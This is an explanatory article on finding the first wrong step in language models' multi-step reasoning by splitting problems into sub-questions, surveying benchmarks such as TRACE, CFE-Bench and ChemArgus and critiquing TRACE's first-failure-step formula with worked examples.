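# Finding the first wrong step in multi-step reasoning by splitting a problem into sub-questions

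## What is a first wrong step, and why look for it?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, usually solves a multi-step problem by writing out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. When the answer is wrong, the early steps are often correct, but a later step contains a mistake that carries through to the end. That step is the first wrong step. People look for it to debug a model and to judge its reasoning separately from its answers.

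Many tests of language models score only the final answer. This score is easy to compute, but it does not show where a wrong solution failed or whether the reasoning behind a right one is sound.

Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) measured both gaps in *EngTrace*, using examination-style engineering problems. Their software generates each problem together with every intermediate quantity of a correct solution, so they could check 24,750 responses from eleven models against known values. Wrong responses from the four lowest-scoring models still contained 46% to 59% of the correct intermediate values, and chance matches would explain at most 17.5%. Most of the wrong responses from Claude Sonnet 5, one of the strongest models tested, contained every correct intermediate value but the wrong final answer.

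Responses with correct final answers sometimes contained arithmetic errors. A program recomputed the arithmetic shown in each response and flagged at least one calculation in 0.6% to 23.2% of correct answers, depending on the model. A domain expert reviewed 189 of these flags and confirmed 171. The rates varied partly because the model with the highest rate showed about ten calculations per response, while the others showed three to six. Among the five best models, only three of the ten possible pairs differed in final-answer accuracy by more than chance would explain.

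### The pens and the notebooks

A small shopping problem can show how a mistake spreads. A customer buys twelve pens at 3 dollars each and five notebooks at 4 dollars each, with 10% off the total. How much does the customer pay?

A sub-question is a smaller question whose answer the solver needs for the main problem, and a sub-answer is the model's answer to it. A run is one attempt in which the model answers all the sub-questions and then the main question. A checker compares each sub-answer with a reference answer, which comes either from an expert or from the majority of several runs. Two runs of the same model on the same problem can differ because models normally choose their words partly at random.

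Some sub-questions depend on the answers to others. A dependency graph is a diagram, without loops, that shows these dependencies. Here the cost of the pens (Q1) and the cost of the notebooks (Q2) depend only on the text of the problem. The total (Q3) depends on both costs, the discount (Q4) depends on the total, and the final answer depends on the total and the discount. In the run below, the model multiplies 4 dollars by six notebooks instead of five.

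| | Question | Needs | Reference answer | Answer in this run | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | What do the pens cost? | problem text | 36 | 36 | none |
| Q2 | What do the notebooks cost? | problem text | 20 | 24 | original |
| Q3 | What is the total before the discount? | Q1, Q2 | 56 | 60 | inherited |
| Q4 | How much is the discount? | Q3 | 5.60 | 6 | inherited |
| Final | What does the customer pay? | Q3, Q4 | 50.40 | 54 | inherited |

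The answer to Q2 is an original error, a wrong answer that the model reached from correct inputs. The three answers below it are inherited errors, which are wrong but follow correctly from an earlier wrong answer. The model correctly added 36 and 24, took a tenth of 60, and subtracted it.

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, distinguish "native" from "accumulation" errors in nearly the same way. If the model had added 36 and 24 and got 70, the step would have both a wrong input and a new mistake. They class such a step as native because the step itself contains a flaw.

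Four of the five answers in the table are wrong, but the model made only one mistake, in Q2. Counting wrong steps therefore overstates the number of mistakes, by an amount that depends on where the mistake falls. A mistake in Q4 would have made only two answers wrong. In Mukherjee and colleagues' data on 607 solutions to mathematics problems, 764 steps were native errors and 741 were accumulation errors, so about half of the wrong steps were inherited. This split is only a rough guide, because the researchers had one model plant mistakes in 190 of the solutions and another label the steps. When they checked 71 samples by hand, they found problems with the error labels in five.

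Graders disagree about how to mark steps that inherit an earlier error. School examiners have a rule called "error carried forward", under which a learner may still earn marks for later working that is correct given the earlier mistake (Cambridge International, *Science mark scheme terms for teachers*). An examiner who applied it here would take marks off for the 24 and could give credit for the 60, the 6 and the 54. Under the annotation rules of *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, a later step is wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, and annotators label it with the original error's type where they can. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), the researchers discarded every step after the first wrong one because they found it ambiguous whether a correct calculation on a wrong number is itself correct.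 *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by asking only for the earliest error. The run in the table therefore has one wrong step or four, depending on the rule, but the first is Q2 under all of them.

The earliest wrong sub-answer is also the logical place to start because it cannot be an inherited error. Every sub-answer before it is right, so its inputs are right. This assumes that the reference answers are correct and that the order of the questions respects the dependency graph. Later wrong answers may be inherited or new. Suppose the model had also priced the pens at 39 dollars. Q1 would then be the first wrong answer, but the dependency graph, unlike the order of the list, would show that Q2 doesn't use Q1's answer, so the 24 would still be a new error.

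An error can look harmless at the step where the model makes it. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the step that introduces an error from the step where it first becomes visible. For example, a written solution might state that the notebooks cost 24 dollars, which is plausible at 4 dollars each and consistent with the later arithmetic. A reader who checks each line only against the lines before it may miss this error and object to a later line instead.

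Locating the first wrong step also matters for correcting it. *HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that language models are poor at locating their own reasoning errors but can correct them when given the location.

### Right answers from wrong working

Now suppose the model makes two mistakes that cancel out. It prices the pens at 32 dollars and the notebooks at 24, but still gets the correct total of 56, discount of 5.60 and final answer of 50.40. If only the final answer is scored, the run gets full marks. *TRACE* (Imani, Moon and colleagues, 2025), a framework for checking how models reason about images and text, uses the term silent error for a wrong intermediate answer in a run whose final answer is right.

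Errors that cancel each other out are one of several ways a flawed solution can reach the right answer. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) categorizes such cases in one small model's mathematical solutions. A solution may find x = −5 when the correct value is x = 5, but still give the right answer because the question asks for the absolute value. It may cross out the two sixes in 16/64 and get 1/4, which happens to be right. Or it may state the correct value after confused working that does not lead to it.

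Comparing sub-answers with references would expose the −5 if someone asked for x. It would miss the error behind the 1/4, because the value is right and only the reason for it is wrong. Gull and colleagues ran into this limit when they planted 60 misstated rules behind correct answers, and their automatic checks on values and arithmetic flagged none of them.

The frequency of silent errors is harder to measure. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (about one in six) contained a reasoning error. The lead author had to decide the label in 16 of those 24 cases, so the figure depends heavily on one person's judgement.

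*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) studied reasoning over supplied documents and found that 49.5% of solutions with at least one unsupported step still reached the right answer. This is a share of the flawed solutions, not of the correct ones. Calculated the same way, the physics figure is 24 out of 107, or 22%. The choice of material probably explains part of the remaining gap. Pham and colleagues built their test set from solutions on which automatic judges had disagreed, and a step that a document doesn't support may still be true.

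### Three different targets

"The first error" can mean at least three things, and each can give a different result for the same run. Suppose the model begins its written working by claiming that the discount covers only the pens, then retracts this a line later. It answers Q1 with 35. When it reaches the total, however, it recalculates twelve times three as 36 and adds its Q2 answer, 24. The run ends at 54, as before.

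The earliest false statement is the claim about the discount, and this is the kind of error Yeadon and colleagues look for. They define the first error as the first numbered step that contains a false claim about the question, the underlying physics or mathematics, or the earlier steps of the solution. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false claim made along the way is. They chose this definition over the step most responsible for the final answer because assigning blame would require a second, less reliable judgement. The task is hard even without that judgement. Physicists reviewed most of the solutions, and a debate between two AI models covered all of them. Where both reviews identified a step, they agreed on which one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected from guessing.

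The earliest wrong sub-answer is the 35 given for Q1. Imani and colleagues use this idea in their first failure step, which is the earliest sub-question that the model answers differently from the reference in a run with a wrong final answer. Comparing two short answers takes much less judgement than checking an argument for false claims, but the result depends on which sub-questions are asked. If the first sub-question had asked for the total, the first error found would have been the 60, and the 35 would have been missed.

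The error that caused the wrong result is the 24 given for Q2. If only the 35 is corrected, the run still ends at 54, but correcting the 24 changes the result to 50.40. Zhu and colleagues similarly define the root cause as the earliest step whose correction can recover the right outcome. The word "earliest" matters because replacing the total of 60 with 56 in the run from the table would also correct the final answer, even though the error in the total was inherited from an earlier step.

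A causal target must also exclude mistakes that the model later corrects. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, point out that in long chains of thought, the steps after an error may either build on it or correct it, so a first error may not affect the answer. *InT* (2026) reserves "critical error" for a mistake that disrupts the argument and that no later step corrects or disputes, which would exclude the withdrawn claim about the discount.

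*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a study of failures by AI systems that carry out long tasks, distinguishes two steps that can be considered causes of a failure. The origin is the earliest step that deviated in a way that led to the failure. The decisive step is the one whose correction would have avoided it. These can be different steps without either label being wrong, but the study counts an origin placed after the decisive step as a real disagreement.

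Some researchers look for the error by asking the model the sub-questions and comparing each answer with a reference answer. Others judge the steps of a solution the model has already written, usually to identify the first wrong one. This task is called step-level error detection.

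## How is a problem split into sub-questions, and does the split change how the model solves it?

Checking sub-answers against references requires sub-questions, but most problems can be split in more than one sensible way, and a poor split can hide an error or produce a new one. Researchers have made sub-questions in four main ways: a model writes them, people take them from an expert's solution, researchers build a problem by joining smaller questions, or experts write the problem as a chain of sub-questions from the start.

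### Four ways to make sub-questions

The easiest way to split a problem is to ask a model to do it. In TRACE, Imani and colleagues have Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, write sub-questions for problems that combine text with an image. In the strategy they call exploration, the model writes sub-questions from the problem alone. In the other, exploitation, it first solves the problem step by step and then turns this candidate solution into sub-questions. Each sub-question comes with a list of the earlier ones it depends on and a note on whether it needs the text or the image. These lists form the dependency graph. The researchers instruct the model to write sub-questions with short answers, such as a number, a label, or yes or no, which are easy to compare.

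Exploration gave about six sub-questions per problem and exploitation about four. Neither clearly led to better results. On problems from MMMU-Pro, a set of college-level questions with images, GPT-4.1 scored 51.8% with exploration and 52.8% with exploitation. Exploitation has an added risk because sub-questions taken from a wrong solution may follow the same mistaken approach.

Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested how well models split 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a collection of factual questions that take two to four steps to answer. MuSiQue includes a correct split for each question, so they could count how many of the correct sub-questions and dependencies a model recovered. The best models made almost no mistakes when they were given the correct sub-questions and only had to connect them. Writing the sub-questions was harder, especially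 for longer problems.

| Model | Sub-questions recovered, two-step problems | Sub-questions recovered, four-step problems | Dependencies recovered, two-step problems | Dependencies recovered, four-step problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 59% | 78% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 72% | 82% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 92% | 92% | 81% |

On four-step questions, Llama 3.1 70B wrote about one sub-question too few on average. Even when given the correct sub-questions, it replaced an intermediate dependency in the graph with a direct link to the final question in 19.2% of cases. In the shopping problem, this would mean linking the cost of the notebooks to the final payment instead of to the total. The wrong total of 60 would then look like an original error, because the graph would no longer show that it came from the notebook cost of 24.

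These scores may understate the models' ability. A program matched the sub-questions to MuSiQue's by similarity, so a valid but different split could lose points. The best model in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

*Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from instructors' solutions. Its benchmark, CFE-Bench, contains 449 problems from university homework and exams, mostly in physics, mathematics and engineering. A small GPT model split each solution into units, each with a question and its answer. People then checked that every question was unambiguous and that every answer was correct and easy to verify. Solutions average about eleven units.

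The instructions for splitting up a solution say that a question must not contain its own answer. "Identify that the value is 9.8 m/s^2" is therefore not allowed, but asking for the standard value of gravitational acceleration is. The solver must also be able to answer each question from the problem and the earlier units alone. Without this rule, a question could rely on a fact that appears only in the instructor's solution.

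One CFE-Bench problem asks for the current through a short circuit between two metal plates that enclose a slightly conducting material. The solution is split into eleven units. The first is to find a formula for the current density, and the second is to relate the electric field to the charge using Gauss's law. Later units substitute one formula into another until two terms cancel, and the last gives a current of zero.

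A third way is to build the problem from small questions, so that nobody has to split it afterwards. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, began with two-step questions from MuSiQue. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write further questions from a large database of facts and join everything into four-step problems, each with at least one mathematical step. One of these problems concerns the home country of the author of the play *Candida*. It asks which political party there was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose three people from seven. The sub-questions are:

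1. Who wrote *Candida*? (Bernard Shaw)
2. Which country was Shaw a citizen of? (Ireland)
3. How many three-person committees can seven people form? (35)
4. Which Irish party was founded 35 years before 1968? (Fine Gael)

Question 4 depends on questions 2 and 3, while question 3 depends only on the text. Ten trained students spent about 300 hours reviewing 1,172 candidate problems, and 967 passed. Their checks included whether a solver could reach the answer without completing every step. Such shortcuts are hard to rule out. In this example, all four answer options are Irish parties, so a solver who sees the options can skip the first two sub-questions.

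In the chemistry benchmark *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), experts write each problem as an ordered series of sub-questions that share the same background. Later sub-questions reuse earlier results. Each sub-question has a rubric, a list of points that an answer can earn separately, so an answer can be partly right. Experts review the candidate problems, the team tries them on models, and students take them in a pilot. The team keeps only problems that are correct, possible to score and hard enough.

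*Break It Down* (2020) introduced BREAK, a collection of more than 83,000 question splits written by crowd workers. BREAK has reference answers only for the main questions, as *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) points out, so it can't show which sub-answer was wrong. *SciCode* (2024) divides 80 research coding problems into 338 smaller ones. Experts prepared these problems, but *SciCode-Verified* (2026) reports that defects in SciCode made models look worse at scientific coding than they were.

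Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, collected 2,780 yes-or-no questions whose wording does not reveal the steps needed to answer them. To answer the title question, a solver has to think of comparing Aristotle's lifetime with when the laptop was invented. When two workers split the same question independently, they followed the same reasoning path in 44 of 50 cases. This suggests that people often agree on how to split a problem, at least when it is short, as these questions were, averaging about three steps. However, the workers normally received the question writer's supporting facts as a guide.

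### How a split can fail

Imani and colleagues require a set of sub-questions to have three properties: completeness, independence and soundness.

A complete set of sub-questions supplies everything the main question needs, including any information in the image, and repeats nothing. One TRACE problem shows iron filings around three magnets and asks which poles are the same kind as pole R. The sub-questions ask for the direction of the field at each of the six poles. If the one about pole Y were missing, a model that no longer had the image could not answer the main question. Its wrong answer would look like a reasoning failure, but the missing sub-question would be the cause.

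Repetition causes a different problem, because each unnecessary sub-question gives the model another chance to make a mistake that has no effect on the result. A checker could then report that mistake as the first failure. For example, another TRACE set has eight sub-questions about a planet's orbit, and four of them concern its eccentricity, a number that describes the orbit's shape. The first sub-question has already established that the orbit is an ellipse, which settles at least three of the four.

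Independence means that each sub-question relies only on the original problem and the earlier sub-questions that the graph lists for it. Suppose the graph for the shopping problem left out the link between the total and the discount. A model that answered the discount question in a separate conversation would have to guess the total. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of failure, in which the model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without further context and then asked them again without fixing them.

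A set of sub-questions is sound only if the model can answer each one, none overlap, and none gives away the final answer. Geva and colleagues give "What items did Aristotle use?" as a simple example of an unanswerable sub-question. No source is likely to list them all.

One of TRACE's own examples has a less obvious flaw. A circle with its centre at the origin O has a radius of 13, and the line y = kx − 3k + 4 cuts it at points B and C. The problem asks for the shortest possible length of BC. If d is the distance from O to the line, then

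BC = 2√(13² − d²).

The length is therefore smallest when d is largest. The line's equation can also take the form y − 4 = k(x − 3), which shows that the line passes through the point (3, 4) for every value of k. Its distance from O is

d = |4 − 3k| / √(k² + 1),

which can be anything from 0 to 5. The greatest distance, 5, gives the shortest length, 24.

The sub-question is only to find "the distance" from O to the line, and the reference answer is 5. The model answered 4, which Imani and colleagues mark as the first failure. But 4 is the correct distance when k = 0, and the model's final answer, 6√17 (about 24.7), is the correct length of BC for that line. The model's error was failing to find the line that makes BC shortest, which was not part of the sub-question. The comparison correctly flagged a failed run but described the error badly.

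A better sub-question would ask for the greatest distance as k varies, but that wording would also give the model the central idea of the solution. Leaks of this kind are harder to detect than leaks of the final answer. In TRACE, Llama 4 Maverick removes sub-questions that essentially repeat the main question, and people inspect 5% of the sub-question sets. Experts read 100 of the splits that Geva and colleagues collected and judged that 11 might depend on already knowing the answer.

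### How finely a split can place an error

A checker can trace an error only to a sub-question, not to a particular step within it. If the first sub-question of the shopping problem asked for the total and the model answered 60, the checker could not tell whether the model had misread a price, miscounted the notebooks, multiplied wrongly or added wrongly. In the circle problem, the model has to find the fixed point, realise that the most distant line gives the shortest length, and calculate the distance. A mistake in any of these steps could lead to the same wrong answer.

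A model can answer every sub-question correctly and still get the main question wrong by combining the answers badly. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), which studies two-step questions in different languages, calls this a compositional failure. When this happens, comparing sub-answers can show only that the error came after the last one.

A finer split narrows the gaps, but it needs more reference answers and gives the model more help. In the CFE-Bench problem about the metal plates, the second unit specifies Gauss's law, so a model that would have chosen the wrong law by itself cannot make that mistake. A very fine split can also produce units that add little information. For example, the last two units of the same solution state that the current divided by the plate area is zero, and then that the current is zero.

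The rubrics in *ChemArgus* offer a way around this trade-off. Because a grader awards points for separate parts of an answer, a lost point can show where the model went wrong without an extra sub-question. The drawback is that explanations have to be judged. In *ChemArgus*, programs check formal answers such as equations and computed values, but a language model grades the explanations, and people review the uncertain cases.

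### Do the sub-answers show how the model reasons unaided?

Users normally give a model the whole problem and let it decide how to proceed. A model that answers sub-questions is doing a different task, because someone else has already chosen the steps. It may therefore make different errors than it would if it solved the whole problem on its own.

The split can also come from another model. In TRACE, Llama 4 Maverick writes the sub-questions that GPT-4.1 and other models answer, so even exploitation follows Maverick's solution rather than theirs. Instructors' solutions may also differ from a model's. Gao and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash's solutions to text-only problems had 12.2 steps on average, compared with 10.7 in the instructors' solutions. This is only weak evidence of a different approach, since the model may have used the same approach but divided it into smaller steps.

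Changes in accuracy better indicate whether the split matters. In TRACE, before filtering, sub-questions lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy from 54.3% to 48.2% on MMMU-Pro and Llama 4 Maverick's from 79.9% to 70.9% on TIGER, a set of problems with verifiable solutions. But the models could no longer see the image when they reached the main question and had to rely on what the sub-answers had recorded from it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of removing the image. Imani and colleagues attribute the drop to missing visual information. The size of the drop is also uncertain, because the other pre-filtering scores reported earlier for GPT-4.1, 51.8% and 52.8%, are only about two points below its unaided 54.3%.

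Imani and colleagues then discarded every set of sub-questions whose average accuracy was below the baseline, the model's accuracy without sub-questions. This removes some bad splits, but it also biases the results. Suppose splitting had no effect, and chance alone made half the sets score above the baseline and half below. Discarding the lower half would leave an apparent improvement, so a gain measured after this filter is not good evidence that sub-questions help. The filter also removes sets that led the model into new errors, so we can't tell from the remaining runs how often this happens.

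In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They took 1,433 factual questions from six collections, checked every split by hand, and had nine models answer from memory in three ways: answering the question directly, working through all the sub-questions in one response, or answering each sub-question separately without seeing the main question.

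Smaller models often improved a lot. On one collection, Qwen2.5-72B rose from 31.7% when it answered directly to 61.0% when it received the sub-questions separately. The strongest models gained little or got worse. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1 fell from 53.9% to 46.1% with separate sub-questions, but gained 0.4 points when it worked through them all in one response. Its loss there seems to come more from hiding the rest of the problem than from the split itself.

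The direct and split methods also often gave different final answers. On MuSiQue, they agreed on only 59.7% of questions even among the most accurate models. Some of this disagreement may be random variation between runs, although most of the models in this test used settings that minimise it. When the answers differ, the first wrong sub-answer can explain the split answer but not necessarily the direct one. A model can also get a sub-question wrong when its direct answer is right. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* describes models that did this on two-step questions.

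Models can also write their own sub-questions while solving a problem. In *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, Amjith (2026) trained a small model to do this for questions about images, rewarding it only when it used sub-questions and reached the right answer. On 500 questions about photographs, the trained model correctly answered 69 (14%) that the untrained model had missed, but missed 42 (8%) that the untrained model had got right.

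Most of this net gain came from the training rather than the sub-questions. The untrained model scored 46.8%, a model that Amjith trained to answer directly scored 51.6%, and the one with sub-questions scored 52.2%. The last two scores differ by only three questions.

The effect of the sub-questions is clearer when the same trained model answers with and without them. On CLEVR, a set of questions about pictures of simple shapes, the model scored 97.6% without sub-questions and 81.0% with them. Many of these questions needed only one step, so the extra steps mainly added chances for error. On the photographs, the same model scored 47.8% without sub-questions and 52.2% with them, though it had been trained for that format. Some sub-questions only reworded the original question. For a question about which sport people were playing, for example, the model might ask what activity they were doing.

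These results show that sub-questions can change which problems a model gets right. In an older experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether sub-questions also change how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model from the Claude 1.3 generation. The model either wrote an ordinary chain of thought, wrote and answered sub-questions in one conversation, or answered each sub-question in a separate conversation before combining the answers.

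In one test, researchers planted a mistake in the model's reasoning, had the model continue from there, and checked whether its final answer changed. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer before the model began.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions in one conversation | Sub-questions in separate conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
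| Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion (percentage points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

A planted mistake rarely changed the final answer when the model used an ordinary chain of thought, but changed it about three times as often when the model used sub-questions. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conclude that splitting a question makes the written reasoning more faithful, meaning that it better reflects how the model reached its answer. The evidence is mixed for sub-questions answered in one conversation, which made the model more vulnerable to a wrong suggestion than an ordinary chain of thought did. The researchers tested only one model, now several generations old, and could not observe its actual reasoning directly.

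Because the final answer depends more on the sub-answers in a split run, a wrong sub-answer is more likely to affect it, which makes the error worth locating. But if a model relies more on its written steps when it answers sub-questions, the split has changed the process that the checker is trying to study.

A partial safeguard is to give the model the whole problem as well and check whether it reaches the same wrong answer. If it also gets 54 dollars for the shopping problem without the sub-questions, a miscount of the notebooks becomes a more plausible explanation, but not a certain one. The model could have found the correct total of 56 dollars and then subtracted 2 dollars instead of 10%.

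## How is the first wrong sub-answer found?

Once a problem has sub-questions, a checker still has to work out which sub-answers are wrong. TRACE takes its reference answers from the model's own runs. Imani and colleagues, who work at Meta, released it in December 2025 and published it at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026. The procedure has four steps:

1. A model answers all the sub-questions and then the main question. It repeats this from scratch until there are K runs.
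2. The checker collects the K answers to each sub-question.
3. The most common answer to a sub-question becomes its majority answer.
4. In every run with a wrong final answer, the checker reports the lowest-numbered sub-question on which that run disagrees with the majority.

The sub-question reported in step 4 is the first failure step, or FFS. If Aᵢⱼ is the answer to sub-question i in run j, and Mᵢ is the majority answer to that sub-question, then

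FFS(j) = min { i : Aᵢⱼ ≠ Mᵢ and run j has a wrong final answer }.

Here "min" picks the smallest number in the set. Imani and colleagues make the runs differ by varying the temperature between 0 and 0.5. Temperature controls how random a model's word choices are. They do not state K. They take the majority only over "consistent paths", but do not define which runs count as consistent.

One example from the paper uses a rectangle OABC, with O at the origin, A on the x-axis, C on the y-axis and B at (3, 2). Point D lies on side AB and point E on side BC, each one unit from B. The problem is to find where B lands when the corner is folded along the line DE.

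| | Question | Majority answer | Answer in this run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Where is B? | (3, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Q2 | How long is BD? | 1 | 1 |
| Q3 | How long is BE? | 1 | 1 |
| Q4 | Where is D? | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Q5 | Where is E? | (2, 2) | (3, 1) |
| Q6 | What is the slope of DE? | −1 | undefined |
| Q7 | What is the equation of DE? | y = −x + 4 | x = 3 |
| Main | Where does B land? | (2, 1) | (3, 0) |

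The final answer is wrong, and the run first disagrees with the majority at Q5, so its FFS is 5. E should be one unit to the left of B. The model instead put it one unit below B, at the same point as D, and then described DE as a vertical line.

### How much the runs agree

TRACE also measures how closely each run agrees with the others. For each sub-answer, the checker counts the runs that gave the same answer, including the run itself. The average of these counts over one run's sub-answers is its path mean consistency. The average over all runs of the same problem is the global mean consistency. A run's consistency gap is its path mean consistency minus the global mean consistency.

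Suppose a model attempts the shopping problem five times. The table shows each answer, invented for this example, with the number of runs that gave it in brackets.

| Run | Pens | Notebooks | Total | Discount | Final answer | Path mean consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 36 (5) | 20 (4) | 56 (4) | 5.60 (3) | 50.40 | 4.0 (80%) | +0.5 (+10 points) |
| 4 | 36 (5) | 24 (1) | 60 (1) | 6 (1) | 54 | 2.0 (40%) | −1.5 (−30 points) |
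| 5 | 36 (5) | 20 (4) | 56 (4) | 5 (1) | 51 | 3.5 (70%) | 0 |

The global mean consistency is 3.5, or 70% of the five runs. The FFS is the answer about notebooks in run 4 and the answer about the discount in run 5. Each of these runs has one original error, but run 4 scores much lower because two more of its answers inherit the error. The score depends on where the mistake falls, as a count of wrong steps would.

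The paper defines agreement as a number of runs, which would put every average between 1 and K, the total number of runs. But it reports values such as 0.907, so the researchers presumably divided by K. Since they don't state K, a reader can't convert these fractions back into runs. Because every run agrees with itself, the lowest possible score is 1/K, or 0.20 with five runs.

Correct runs agreed with the others more than incorrect runs did for every model that Imani and colleagues report:

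| Model | Problems | Path mean consistency, correct runs | Path mean consistency, incorrect runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | MMMU-Pro | 0.907 | 0.787 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | MMMU-Pro | 0.903 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | MMMU-Pro | 0.853 | 0.772 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | TIGER | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Some of this difference probably comes from how hard the problems are. On an easy problem, most runs agree and most are correct, so the averages could differ even if agreement didn't help separate correct runs from incorrect ones on the same problem. The consistency gap is a fairer measure because it compares a run only with other runs of the same problem. In the researchers' plot for TIGER, the gaps of correct runs cluster slightly above zero, while those of incorrect runs spread widely and often fall below it.

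Another measure, path Z-score consistency, also reflects how evenly a run agrees with the others. It subtracts the run's mean agreement from its total agreement, divides by the standard deviation across sub-questions, and takes the logarithm. This score is harder to interpret because it rises with the number of sub-questions even when agreement stays the same, and because it is undefined for a run that agrees equally on every sub-question, where the standard deviation is zero.

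Imani and colleagues use the two means to sort runs into three regions. A run is "reliable-correct" if the global mean consistency of its problem reaches a chosen threshold and its own mean is at least as high as the global mean. It is "reliable-incorrect" if the global mean is below the threshold and its own mean is below the global mean. All other runs are "uncertain". For GPT-4.1 on MMMU-Pro, 73.7% of reliable-correct runs were right, and 80.5% of reliable-incorrect runs were wrong.

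These percentages mean little without the base rate, the model's overall accuracy. With sub-questions, GPT-4.1 scored 48.2% on MMMU-Pro before the researchers filtered out the weaker sets. A run in the reliable-correct region was 25.5 percentage points more likely to be right than an average run, and a run in the reliable-incorrect region was 28.7 points more likely to be wrong.

However, the regions probably describe only the runs that remained after filtering, and the paper doesn't report the overall accuracy of those runs, which filtering should have raised. If 60% of them were right, the reliable-correct region's advantage would shrink to 13.7 points and the reliable-incorrect region's would grow to 40.5 points. The sorting may therefore be better at identifying wrong runs than right ones.

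More than a quarter of the "reliable-correct" runs were actually wrong. Run 5 in the invented example shows how this can happen. Its only mistake is in the last sub-question, so its mean equals the global mean, and it would count as reliable-correct at any threshold up to 0.70.

Imani and colleagues also don't report how well agreement between runs on the final answer alone predicts correctness. Counting those agreements requires no sub-questions, so without this comparison their results can't show how much the sub-questions add to the prediction.

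### Where the formula and the description differ

Imani and colleagues describe the FFS as the earliest sub-question whose incorrect answer "propagates to a wrong final outcome". The formula requires a sub-answer that disagrees with the majority and a wrong final answer, but it doesn't test whether one led to the other.

Sometimes it is easy to see how a wrong sub-answer could lead to a wrong final answer. Imani and colleagues give a problem about two cylindrical resistors of the same length and material, where Y is twice as wide as X and has resistance R. X has a quarter of Y's cross-section, so its resistance is 4R. The total is 5R if the resistors are in series and 4R/5 if they are in parallel. The runs disagree about which arrangement the picture shows, and one of the wrong final answers is 4R/5, which a model would get by mistaking series for parallel.

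The folded rectangle fits the description less well because the misplaced E does not fully explain the final answer, although the researchers write that the error propagates to that answer. B is on the line x = 3, so folding along that line would leave it at (3, 2). The run's answer was (3, 0), which is where B would land if the fold were horizontal and passed through (3, 1). The model must have made another mistake after Q5 or stopped using its own equation, so correcting E might not have been enough to fix the result.

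The formula can also pick out an error that had no effect on the final answer. Suppose that in the run with two cancelling mistakes, pens at 32 dollars and notebooks at 24, the model also calculates the discount as 5 dollars and gives a final answer of 51. The FFS is the sub-answer for the pens. But the total of 56 was right, so if the model worked from that total, only the discount explains the wrong final answer. A substitution test could check this by replacing a sub-answer and running the rest again.

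The formula doesn't find an FFS in every run. It finds none if every sub-answer matches the majority but the model combines them badly. It also finds none if the final answer is right, so it can't detect silent errors. Path mean consistency can give some sign of them because it doesn't depend on the final answer.

The numbering also makes the FFS arbitrary when two wrong sub-answers don't depend on each other. For example, if a run wrongly prices the pens at 39 dollars and the notebooks at 24, the FFS is the pens' price only because that question comes first on the list.

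One of the paper's illustrations avoids this problem. The task is to find the tangent of angle A in a triangle ABC drawn on a grid. The first three sub-questions cover the coordinates of the corners, and the next two cover the slopes of AB and AC. The runs give different coordinates for A and B but the same ones for C. Imani and colleagues label both A and B as "first points of inconsistency" and use the dependency graph to attribute the inconsistent slopes to them, although their formula would return only one sub-question per run.

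The illustration also uses "first" differently, marking sub-questions on which the runs disagree with each other, whereas the formula compares one run with a majority answer. The example about a planet's orbit has the same inconsistency. One run places the foci of the ellipse at points B and C, another places them at A and C, and both reach wrong final answers. The researchers mark this sub-question as the first failure, but two runs that disagree have no majority, so the comparison can't show which run failed there.

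Imani and colleagues illustrate the FFS with worked cases like these but do not test it against human labels of the first error. Its accuracy is therefore unknown, although they state that their metrics "reliably localize reasoning failures". The results on agreement don't establish its accuracy either, because they concern whether a run is wrong rather than where it goes wrong.

### Using the dependency graph

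With the graph, we can use a better rule and report every wrong sub-answer whose inputs are all correct. In the run with pens at 39 and notebooks at 24, this rule returns both prices, whatever their order on the list. It leaves out the total and the discount because each has a wrong input.

If a run contains any wrong sub-answer, the rule finds at least one error. We can start from any wrong answer and check its inputs. If one of them is wrong, we move to it and check its inputs in turn. The graph has no loops, so this search must end at a wrong answer whose inputs are all right.

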